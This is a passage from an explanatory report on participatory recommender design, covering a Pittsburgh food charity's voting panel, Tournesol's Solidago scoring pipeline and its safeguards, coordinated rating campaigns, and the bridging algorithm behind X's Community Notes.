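| Pantry worker | pantry | shelter | club |

The shelter wins with 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, against 4 for the pantry and 0 for the club. If the driver began to care more about need and ranked the pantry above the shelter, the pantry would win by 5 points to 4, as one would expect in a vote.

More oddly, a voter's opinion of the club can decide between the shelter and the pantry, even though the club comes last either way. If the driver's ranking stays as it is in the table, but the pantry worker decides the club is not too far away after all and moves it above the shelter, the shelter falls to 4 points, level with the pantry. If ties go to whoever has waited longest, the pantry now gets the bread, although nobody has changed their mind about the shelter and the pantry, and two of the three voters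 still prefer the shelter.

The pantry worker could also move the club dishonestly, to help the pantry. Lee's team thought this would rarely work, because each model votes on many donations that its owner cannot foresee, but they had not tested this in real use. Someone from a large pantry could still help that pantry over time by giving size a high weight.

Comparing each pair of recipients by majority vote would stop the club from affecting the choice between the other two, but it can produce no winner. Suppose the dispatcher ranks shelter, pantry, club; the driver ranks pantry, club, shelter; and the pantry worker ranks club, shelter, pantry. Two of the three then prefer the shelter to the pantry, two prefer the pantry to the club, and two prefer the club to the shelter.

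The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule would avoid every such problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents his result, no rule for ranking more than two options can meet all five of these conditions: it accepts any combination of individual rankings, always produces an order, respects unanimous preferences, does not let one person's preferences always prevail, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. The Borda count violates the last condition, and majority comparisons do not always produce an order.

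Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the last condition is too strict because it stops a rule from considering how strongly people feel. When the pantry worker ranks the club between the pantry and the shelter, that may reflect a stronger preference for the pantry over the shelter. Maskin replaces the condition with a weaker one that allows for this, and proves that only the Borda count meets it along with several other standard requirements. His proof assumed a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite groups. Still, position in a ranking is a rough guide to strength of feeling when it depends on which organisations are open that afternoon.

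The food project had a more practical reason to use the Borda count. Its voters are models, which correctly predicted about 90% of people's comparisons, according to *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019). The paper proves that under the Borda count, when one recipient has a clear enough lead in people's true rankings, the chance that random prediction errors will reverse the order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. It also constructs a case with wide margins in which rules based on pairwise majorities would probably get the order wrong.

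All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, participants gave the charity's staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. They reasoned that staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no further part in it after handing over the food. Members of each group shared its votes equally, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100, each person from a recipient organisation had 3, and each donor had fewer than 2.

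### Results on past donations

Lee's team ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018, with 380 organisations eligible to receive them, and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Panel's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
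| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas receiving food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more widely and sent more of it to poorer areas, while also shortening trips. The dispatchers' habits had made all three results worse than they needed to be, so the algorithm could improve them together. A charity whose trips were already as short as possible would have to weigh the first two gains against longer trips.

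The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not take that kind of food, but it did not test whether anyone would answer the phone or whether a driver could be found. It also did not compare the panel's algorithm with a formula written by staff alone. Choosing eligible recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, more equal than the panel's algorithm, so the charity did not need a panel to get an even spread. The panel contributed by deciding how to balance an even spread against need and distance.

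The Gini index also counts donations per organisation, not per person. A carload is about 60 meals. One organisation on the panel served 20 people a month and another served 500, so one carload each would provide 3 meals per person at the first and 0.12 at the second. Participants disagreed about whether to favour large or small organisations, and they gave size little weight.

In interviews, all participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups had increased their trust in both the algorithm and the charity. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how the models predicted the volunteer's own answers. Another volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. Staff learned that they disagreed with one another about the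 size of organisations, and that many volunteers cared less about short drives than staff had assumed.

The participants were willing to give hours of their time, and one donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know the researchers. The study did not measure trust among the hundreds of organisations and drivers outside the panel.

The dispatcher's screen shows each organisation's Borda points, its average rank in each group and the factors on which it stands out. The twelve suggestions often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those choices too. Nearly all participants were glad that a person made the final decision. A staff member said a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

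### What the charity uses now

In 2019, Lee's team planned to put the system into daily use and to explore letting people join or update their models at any time. The charity's dispatchers now use a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which Food Rescue Hero introduced in 2024 and traces to research with Lee. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are near the donor or have waited a long time. Food Rescue Hero does not mention individual models or voting in its description of the tool.

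In 2019, the charity's staff gave the most weight to distance and time since the last donation. The other groups had given similar weight to poverty, income and food access. The new tool uses none of those three, so its rule is closer to the staff's views than to those of the other groups. Food Rescue Hero says that figures on food insecurity are too patchy across the areas it serves, although the 2019 system used census data on income and poverty.

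It seems to spread food more widely. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the quarter of sites that had been receiving the fewest rescues now receive twice as many as before the launch. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group, and some of those sites might have recovered anyway. Lee's lab is still looking for ways to use the participatory method on a larger scale, according to UT Austin's *Current Projects*.

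### The case for co-design, and its costs

Ekstrand, who argued in 2016 for asking users what they think, now wants them to share control of the design. In *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues observe that designers usually choose both a recommender's goals and the tests of whether it meets them. Designers mainly just measure users' behaviour, so the system can only serve values its designers thought of. This matters most when a recommender is meant to do social good, because people disagree about what is good. The people affected should therefore help decide whether to build a recommender at all, what it is for, what data it uses and how to judge it.

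They describe a scale that runs from consultation, where designers ask for opinions, to co-production, where participants have an equal say over goals and outcomes. The Pittsburgh panel was in between, because its members' models went directly into the algorithm but the researchers chose the factors, proposed the voting rule and picked the measures of success. Under full co-production, the panel would also have had an equal say in whether the system was ready to use. That would be hard to arrange, since unfairness to an organisation may show up only across thousands of recommendations, and few participants have experience with the statistics needed to detect it. Ekstrand and colleagues expect the approach to start with small systems that have a well-defined purpose, and the feeds that users build and maintain on Bluesky are about that size.

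Even a small system takes a lot of time and effort to design this way. The Pittsburgh project took a year, and a third of the panel left before the end. It also relied on a list of factors short enough to discuss, whereas a large platform's formula may have hundreds of terms. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave stakeholders out when everyone accepts the goal, such as when a charity only wants to minimise driving time. Saxena, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, still called participatory algorithm design an emerging practice.

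A small panel of volunteers can also make a decision seem more legitimate than it is. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organisations may ignore public input or use it to justify bad outcomes, which other critics call "participation-washing". The Pittsburgh panel's most serious gap is that it included no clients, and this was avoidable. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) describes clients of another food charity giving feedback, volunteering and helping to decide on its programmes.

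Rules also go out of date. A model of someone's views in 2018 would keep voting on their behalf after they had changed their mind or left. The charity has grown from 380 eligible recipients in the 2018 data to about 800, according to a staff member interviewed for *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Its driving directions go out of date too. Since May 2025, the charity has used a language model to sort the comments volunteers leave after trips, identify the donors and recipients with the most problems, and draft corrected directions. The model costs about $15 a year to run, which makes it cheap to review volunteers' feedback continuously. But only a small fraction of volunteers leave comments, and the tool uses them to fix directions and decide whom staff should call, not to change how the charity ranks recipients.

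## Tournesol: volunteers score videos against shared criteria

Tournesol, a Swiss association, scores YouTube videos with a panel similar to the Pittsburgh food charity's, except that anyone can join. Volunteers compare videos two at a time, and software called Solidago combines their answers into a public score for each video. Open membership brings problems that the charity did not have with its 23 panelists, who all judged the same kind of choice: Tournesol's contributors watch different videos, most of them do very little, and some accounts may be fake.

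### Comparing two videos

Tournesol grew out of discussions among researchers at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a co-founder who also makes science videos for YouTube, spent a year building it with a few friends in their spare time, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*.

A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider to show which should be recommended more widely and how strongly they think so. The slider has 21 positions, from 10 in favour of one video, through 0, to 10 in favour of the other. Contributors can't see other people's votes while they compare. Because the question is about what the public should see, a contributor can sincerely favour a lecture they found dull.

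In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) chose not to simply ask for ratings out of five because people use such scales differently. A mathematics video judged by very rigorous viewers could end up with a lower reliability score than a sloppier video judged by lenient ones.

Wide recommendation is the only criterion that contributors see by default. They can also compare the videos on nine others:

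- reliable and not misleading
- clear and pedagogical
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- layman-friendly
- entertaining and relaxing
- encourages better habits
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks, meaning that the video is safe to show to all sorts of viewers

The software scores each video separately on each criterion. Visitors to the website can give each criterion a weight and get a list of videos ranked by the weighted sum of their scores. According to its Firefox listing, Tournesol's browser extension puts its recommendations on YouTube's home page, even for people without a Tournesol account.

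### Trust and voting rights

Solidago has run on the site since September 2023. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, divide it into six modules. The first gives every account a trust score between 0 and 1. An account gets full trust if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where one person can't easily open many addresses, such as who.int. Addresses from Gmail or Proton don't qualify, so their owners need other members to vouch for them:

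trust = email trust + 0.8 × (sum of vouches received), up to a maximum of 1

Each vouch is worth 0.8 times the voucher's trust, divided by the sum of 5 and the number of people they vouch for. A fully trusted member who vouches for one friend gives that friend about 0.13. Vouching for five people gives each of them 0.08, and vouching for 100 gives each less than 0.01. Fake accounts can vouch for other fake accounts, but trust shrinks at every step. Hoang and colleagues prove that one account's vouches cannot add more than four times its own trust across the whole network.

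The second module turns trust into voting rights, separately for each video. A fully trusted account has one vote. Ignoring all the others would shut out most newcomers, and Tournesol's users asked for them to count. Solidago therefore sets an allowance of extra votes for accounts with too little trust:

allowance = 2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the accounts that compared this video)

If 20 fully trusted people have compared a video, the allowance for untrusted accounts is 4 votes. Three newcomers with no trust who also compare it each get a full vote. If 1,000 fake accounts compare it instead, they get 0.004 votes each, for a total of 4 votes against the trusted members' 20.

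Contributors can keep a judgement private, but it then counts half as much because outsiders can't audit it. Tournesol offers this option because someone who publicly recommends a video criticising their government or employer may face retaliation.

### From comparisons to one person's scores

The third module works on each contributor separately. It builds on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 and which underlies chess ratings. Each item has a hidden score, θ, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their scores:

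P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

If A is one point ahead, it wins 73% of the time. The formula covers only wins and losses. In the version Tournesol used in 2021, leaving the slider in the middle to judge two videos equally good had no effect on the scores.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extended the model to graded answers. Let r be the slider position divided by 10, so that it runs from −1 (entirely for B) to 1 (entirely for A), and let d be A's lead, θA − θB. In the version Tournesol uses, the probability of an answer r is proportional to e^(rd). If the videos are equally good, every slider position is equally likely. As A's lead grows, the answers crowd towards A's end, and their average is:

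average r = coth d − 1/d

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. A lead of 1 gives an average answer of 0.31, a lead of 2 gives 0.54 and a lead of 5 gives 0.80.

The software works backwards from the answers to the scores. It looks for the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

0.01 × (sum of all θ²) + sum over comparisons of [ln(sinh d / d) − r × d]

The second part is smallest when the leads match the answers. The first part pulls every score towards 0, so a single comparison doesn't give a video an extreme score. Fageot and colleagues prove that exactly one set of scores minimises the sum, and that a video's score always rises if it does better in a comparison.

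Suppose a contributor has compared three videos:

| Comparison | Slider | r | Lead that gives this answer on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| A over C | 6 | 0.6 | 2.40 |

The leads fit together almost perfectly, because 1.80 + 0.61 = 2.41, even though the slider positions 5 and 2 add up to 7 and not 6. Minimising the sum gives A a score of 1.35, B −0.38 and C −0.97. A's lead over B is slightly less than 1.80 because of the pull towards 0. If the answers had contradicted each other, the scores would have been a compromise between them.

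Fageot and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one comparison, such as a misclick, can move a contributor's scores. At Tournesol's settings, the limit is about 280 points, while the scores in the example span little more than 2. The later modules provide most of the practical protection.

The model cannot infer a person's preferences for videos they have not compared. It gives each of these a score of 0, as *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) points out. In the example, a video the contributor had not compared would rank above B and C, even if the three they chose to compare were their favourites.

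### Putting everyone on one scale

Each contributor's scores average 0, whatever they have watched. One contributor's best of ten bad videos can therefore get the same score as another's best of ten excellent lectures. People also differ in how far they push the slider. The fourth module corrects for both problems using videos that two people have in common.

Suppose Ana has compared two good videos, P and Q. Ben has compared the same two and a very bad one, R.

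| Video | Ana's score | Ben's score | Ben's score, doubled | Then lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Q | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| R | none | −3 | −6 | −9 |

Ana and Ben both prefer P to Q, but they seem to disagree about Q because of what else Ben has seen. Ana scores the two videos 2 points apart and Ben scores them 1 point apart, so the software doubles Ben's scores. It then subtracts 3 from them to line them up with Ana's. Their scores for P and Q now match, and R's score can be compared with Ana's scores.

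Solidago does this for many pairs of people and combines the results with methods similar to a median, so that no single person sets the scale. It adapts a procedure from *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022). The paper proves that a preference shared by everyone will show in the result if enough voters take part, even when each scores only a few items on a personal scale. The original procedure needs fairly active voters, and most Tournesol contributors are not that active. Solidago therefore uses the 100 most active contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1 as a reference group and adjusts everyone else's scales to theirs. This gives the group influence over the scale on which others' opinions are counted.

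Another correction accounts for unknown videos having a score of 0. People mostly bring good videos to Tournesol, so the average video there is probably better than the average one on YouTube. The software therefore raises all the scores until only about 15% fall below 0, which assumes that 15% of the rated videos are worse than a random YouTube video. The team chose 15% after looking at how different values spread the scores, and no one has measured the true figure.

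### One score per video

Solidago's fifth module combines the contributors' scores for a video while limiting each person's influence, whereas a plain average would let one person move the result as far as they liked by giving an extreme score. Each contributor pulls the result towards their own score with a force that can't exceed their voting right. Another force pulls the result towards 0 and grows with its distance from 0. Hoang and colleagues prove that adding or removing one full vote then changes the result by at most 0.1.

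The sixth module turns the result, x, into a readable number between −100 and 100:

displayed score = 100x / √(1 + x²)

Tournesol recommends a video only if it scores at least 20. Two contributors can raise a video's underlying score x to 0.2 at most, which displays as 19.6, so a recommendation needs at least three. The same limit stops fake accounts from getting a video recommended by themselves. If no trusted person has compared the video, all the untrusted accounts together have two votes, however many there are.

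Tournesol also makes the pulls uneven. For a popular video, it aims for the 20th percentile of the contributors' scores, the score that only a fifth of them fall below. Equal pulls would bring the result close to the median instead. Suppose five people all give one video a 1, while another gets 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1. The second has the higher median, 3 against 1, but its 20th percentile is −1, so the first video ranks higher.

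This favours videos that hardly anyone thinks are bad. When Hoang and colleagues varied the percentile on 484 videos with many comparisons, the videos that dropped furthest in the ranking were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat. A well-sourced video on such a subject may rank lower because some contributors dislike its conclusion. X's Community Notes also rewards consensus, but it looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, whereas Tournesol counts low scores the same way whoever gives them.

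### What the security guarantees assume

Each proof covers one module. Hoang and colleagues have no guarantee for the whole pipeline, and they expect to keep changing the algorithms.

The proofs limit each account's influence in proportion to its trust, so their protection depends on trust going to the right accounts. Tournesol's team maintains the list of trusted email domains by hand. If hackers took over a university's mail server, they could create unlimited fully trusted accounts, and every later module would treat those accounts as real people. The team tested the pipeline on simulated users, some of whom reversed all their ratings, but assumed that everyone with a trusted address was honest. In these tests, tighter limits on each person's influence helped when honest users were scarce but reduced accuracy when honest users were common.

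The proofs also don't cover real people with a shared agenda. Fifty members of a campaign group with university email addresses would have fifty votes. Tournesol has no rule against this, and it would be hard to write one without also excluding fifty doctors who agree about vaccines.

### Who takes part, and how much they cover

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is an average of about 19 comparisons per user, but users contribute very unevenly. In 2021, a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings and the majority very few.

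Tournesol is still active and updated its browser extension in May 2026. But the extension's Firefox listing shows only 1,853 users, and even with several times as many on Chrome, the audience would be tiny for a project meant to influence what YouTube recommends to everyone.

YouTube has more than ten billion videos, so Tournesol covers fewer than one in 250,000. Most YouTube videos have hardly any viewers, and a recommender can be useful with a small stock of good ones. A bigger problem is that the comparisons are spread thinly. On the discussion board *Tournesol (English)*, one contributor reported making about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos. Nobody else had compared around half of those videos, so they fell short of the three-contributor threshold. By contrast, another video's score of 37 was based on 136 comparisons by 47 people. Solidago doesn't use a person's comparisons to infer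 their opinions of similar videos, partly because that would let an attacker influence the scores of videos they had never compared.

The founders expected young, male, technically minded people to be overrepresented among volunteers, and the team still suspects large biases. The defence against fake accounts probably adds to these biases, because someone with a university email address gets a full vote immediately, while someone with a Gmail address has to find people to vouch for them. The team has considered giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but that would reward attackers who pretended to belong to one.

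The founders also chose the ten criteria. Contributors can skip any of the optional ones, and visitors can set the weights, but the list existed before most of them arrived, as did the list of factors in the Pittsburgh project. The founders wrote a definition of each criterion but assumed most contributors would go by its name alone. "Diversity and inclusion" can therefore mean quite different things to two people scoring the same video. Some criteria also overlap in practice. In the early data, videos that scored well on reliability also tended to score well on clarity and resilience to backfiring.

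It isn't known whether Tournesol changes what its users watch. Hoang and colleagues list this among the questions they still have to test. Some active users told them that Solidago interpreted their comparisons better than the previous software, but the team did not survey users systematically.

### Coordinated rating inside an ordinary recommender

People who want different recommendations can also try to influence the recommender they already use. TikTok users, for example, have organised to like and comment on videos about books by marginalised authors because they believed the algorithm was holding them back. They have no say in the platform's formula, so they change their own behaviour, which the formula uses as input. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with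 or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

Their mathematical model shows when this can work. In the model, a majority and a minority like entirely different items. The recommender uses a form of collaborative filtering that breaks everyone's ratings down into patterns and keeps only the patterns above a set strength, because it can't learn everything. It then shows each person one item.

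Suppose nine people rate item A at 5, four others rate item B at 5, and nobody likes both. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value in matrix terms, is the rating times the square root of the number of people, so 15 for A and 10 for B. If the recommender drops patterns weaker than 10.5, it discards the second group's preference for B and shows everyone A.

Now two of the nine also rate B at 4, although they don't like it. The weaker pattern rises to about 10.8, so the recommender keeps it. The four minority users get B, and nobody is worse off because the other nine still get A. That includes the two who helped, since they rated A higher than B. But if all nine rate B at 4, the two patterns merge and the recommender shows everyone B, which most of them don't want.

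Fedorova and colleagues prove the general result for an item whose fans like nothing else. A group from the majority can get that item recommended to its fans, without worsening the majority's own recommendations, if the group's false ratings are high enough to lift the pattern above the cutoff but not so high that the recommender treats the helpers as fans. They also give a procedure for calculating a suitable rating, which requires figures that only the platform would normally know, such as the cutoff, although rough estimates can be enough.

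The platform may gain as well. A platform that values accurate recommendations benefits because more people get what they like, and one that values engagement benefits because the campaign itself adds engagement, 8 rating points in the example. The engagement gain follows almost directly from how the model defines engagement, and it wouldn't carry over to a campaign that asked people to stop watching something. Advertisers also might not value insincere likes.

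The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, first on real reading histories and then on altered ones in which 80% of the fans of popular books had also added a book by one of ten little-known authors. When popular books were the alternatives, the model trained on real histories recommended these authors to their own readers between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the author. After the campaign, this rose to at least 90% for every author, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. Each author had only 10 to 26 readers in the test, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a site's mainstream readers.

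Unlike Tournesol, a campaign of this kind can reach everyone on a large platform without asking anyone to install an extension. But it has to be repeated for each neglected item, and it works only as long as the platform doesn't detect the insincere ratings or tolerates them. Fedorova and colleagues note that bots and organised negative reviewers could exploit the same mechanism. Capping each account's influence as strictly as Tournesol does would weaken both these attacks and the book lovers' campaign.

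## Community Notes: agreement across divides as the rule for display

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Fifty like-minded campaigners can have fifty votes on Tournesol, but Community Notes would discount most of their agreement as the result of a shared viewpoint. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar programmes. The news site Indicator pointed out in 2025 that only X shares its data at scale, so most of the evidence comes from X.

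### How a note reaches the public

Twitter started the programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for a small group of American users, and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022. By December 2025, it had 2.2 million notes and 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million people, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

Contributors must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). At first they can only rate notes. They mark each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or neutral language. They can write notes once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict, as Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo explain in *Community Notes* (2025).

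X displays "helpful" notes under the post and hides "not helpful" ones from the public. It labels all other notes "needs more ratings" and shows them only to contributors. X usually locks a note's status after two weeks.

X uses this rule to select notes, not to order posts in its For You feed, which is ranked by engagement. It has tried the same idea on posts only in a small pilot. In June 2025 it began asking a few American contributors to rate posts, as Axios reported in *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). From July, X labelled posts that did well with people of different viewpoints, but it did not announce any change to the order of the feed. Only people in the pilot could see the label, and X called the algorithm "very basic", according to *X is changing Community Notes to show posts liked by users* (2025).

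### From ratings to a helpfulness score

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model they had built at Twitter. It predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
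- Leniency is how much more readily than others this rater does so.
- Viewpoints can be positive or negative. If the rater's and the note's have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, it lowers the prediction.
- Helpfulness is how much better the note does than leniency and viewpoints would lead one to expect.

Nobody tells the software what anyone's politics are. It has only the ratings, and it looks for the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

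sum over all ratings of [(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (mean² + leniency² + helpfulness²) + 0.03 × (rater's viewpoint² + note's viewpoint²)]

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The other two penalize large numbers, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and only the remainder to a note's helpfulness.

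Community Notes uses collaborative filtering, as film recommenders do. A film recommender relies on the match between viewer and film, but Community Notes estimates the match between rater and note so that it can exclude it from the note's score, which is the same for everyone.

X displays a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40. In the original version, the software labelled notes scoring −0.08 or lower "not helpful". It ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had rated fewer than ten notes. It then ran a second time without the raters who had disagreed too often with the results of the first run. X now uses several variants of the model, including less demanding ones for places where the programme is new.

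### Two notes with the same approval

Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, and nine of the ten find each note helpful. To keep the sums short, fix the overall mean at 0.2, everyone's leniency at 0, and viewpoints at −1 for people on the left and +1 for people on the right. Minimising the total then gives these results:

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Displayed? |
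|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −0.10 | 0.61 | yes |
| Note B | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | −0.53 | 0.24 | no |

Birdwatch's first rule, which required 84% helpful ratings, would have displayed both notes. The bridging model attributes most of note B's helpful ratings to its viewpoint. It predicts a rating of 0.97 from a left-wing rater and about −0.1 from a right-wing one, close to the actual ratings of 1 and 0, while giving the note a low helpfulness score.

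If all ten of note B's raters had been left-wing and all had found it helpful, it would have scored only 0.13. Ratings from one side are not enough to determine whether people like a note because it is good or because it fits their views, and the uneven penalties make the model favour the second explanation.

The example also shows that a few raters can determine whether a note is displayed. If the one right-wing rater had found note B helpful, its score would have risen from 0.24 to 0.57, and X would have displayed it. Real notes usually have more raters, with viewpoints spread along a scale, but if one side has barely rated a note, the next few ratings from that side can still change its score a lot.

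### Whose disagreement counts

The model bridges whatever division best explains the ratings, which need not be political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti investigated that division in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (*Science Advances*, 2026), which covers all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. They estimated the politics of accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament each account followed, and compared these estimates with the model's viewpoint numbers.

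In the United States, the viewpoint numbers closely follow the divide between left and right. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fall on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fall on the other. In all 13 countries, an author's position on the main political divide predicted the sign of a note's viewpoint fairly well, with an average score of 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Japan and Brazil, the division also reflected attitudes towards elites.

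A single number per person can represent only one division. If a country is also split by religion or region, a note can pass with support from both political camps even though a religious or regional group rejects it.

### Do the notes work?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the model by surveying Twitter users who were not in the programme. Everyone saw a potentially misleading tweet, and a randomly chosen group also saw a note. In December 2021, with 7,387 respondents and 38 notes, the notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule made them 22% less likely, the same as the average for all the notes tested. The 41% may be too high, because the team used this survey to choose its algorithm. In a second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes, the reduction was 26%.

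Compared with the old rule, bridging raised the notes' perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. A gap remained in the April survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful. Agreement is apparently easier to get among volunteer raters than among the public.

The team also ran an experiment on Twitter, showing notes to some users and hiding them from others. People who saw the notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated tweets.

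*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch from the 84% rule on 28 February 2022. After the switch, contributors divided less neatly into two opposing camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The change also appeared among contributors active in both periods. Ten independent judges rated the later notes higher on average, but they read only 160 notes and the difference could be due to chance. The study had no control group, so other changes on Twitter may explain part of the result.

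Notes have much less effect when they come late. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found notes reduced reposts by about 50% when they appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% when they appeared after about 48 hours. In early 2025, half of the notes that X displayed appeared within about 15 hours of the post. Reposts on X have a half-life of roughly 6 hours, so most of the spreading is over by then.

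### The notes the public never sees

By March 2025, X had displayed 12% of the notes flagging a post as misleading. Contributors had judged 3% "not helpful", and the other 85% had not received a verdict. Indicator found that the monthly share displayed fell from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

The share has since recovered a little, partly because of software that writes notes. It was just under 10% from September 2025 to March 2026, according to figures in R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The notes counted include those arguing that a post needs no correction, which X never displays, so the comparable share would be somewhat higher.

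Many notes aren't shown because too few people rate them. Others have plenty of ratings, most of them positive, but all the support comes from one side. X's software blocks these notes until people with other viewpoints support them too.

Political notes are the most likely to get stuck. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
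|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, which hardly anyone defends. Elon Musk's account had received more notes than any other, but X displayed a note on only 3% of the posts that had received one. For Kamala Harris's campaign account, the figure was below 0.1%.

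A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never appeared, according to Stewart and colleagues. This is more direct evidence that the rule hides good notes than the earlier election figures, because people may write worse notes about elections.

A displayed note can later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that ratings become more polarised after a note is displayed, and that a small group of raters with dissimilar viewpoints can pull its score back below the threshold. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings that the most similar and most dissimilar raters gave after display, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose substantially. The sums for note B suggest why so few raters can have this effect.

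Failing to get a note published also discourages writers. Indicator's co-founder Alexios Mantzarlis and two colleagues compared people whose first note scored just above 0.40 with people whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes were probably about equally good, but those whose note was published were 5% more likely to write another.

### Raters who learn to agree

In September 2022, Twitter began to score contributors on their ratings. A rating raises the contributor's score if it matches the note's final verdict and lowers it if it contradicts the verdict. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five were judged "not helpful".

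The scores are meant to keep out trolls and careless raters. They also give people a reason to guess the verdict instead of saying what they think, and bridging depends on honest disagreement. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the temptation with a simple model:

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to their own opinion. Suppose someone privately rates a note at 0.2 and expects a verdict of 0.8. With ρ at 0.9 they report 0.26, and with ρ at 0.5 they report 0.50. The researchers assume that ρ is lower on controversial notes, where people have more reason to pay attention to what others think. They prove that the algorithm recovers a note's true helpfulness if everyone reports honestly and enough people take part, but that conformity biases the result.

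They then looked for conformity in the public data from June 2022 to May 2023, and found several signs of it:

- The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre.
- Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.
- Minority raters turned away from controversial notes. The share of such notes among their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.
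- On controversial topics, the share of notes that ended up "helpful" rose from 6.1% to 12.6%. On other topics it rose from 6.2% to 19.9%.

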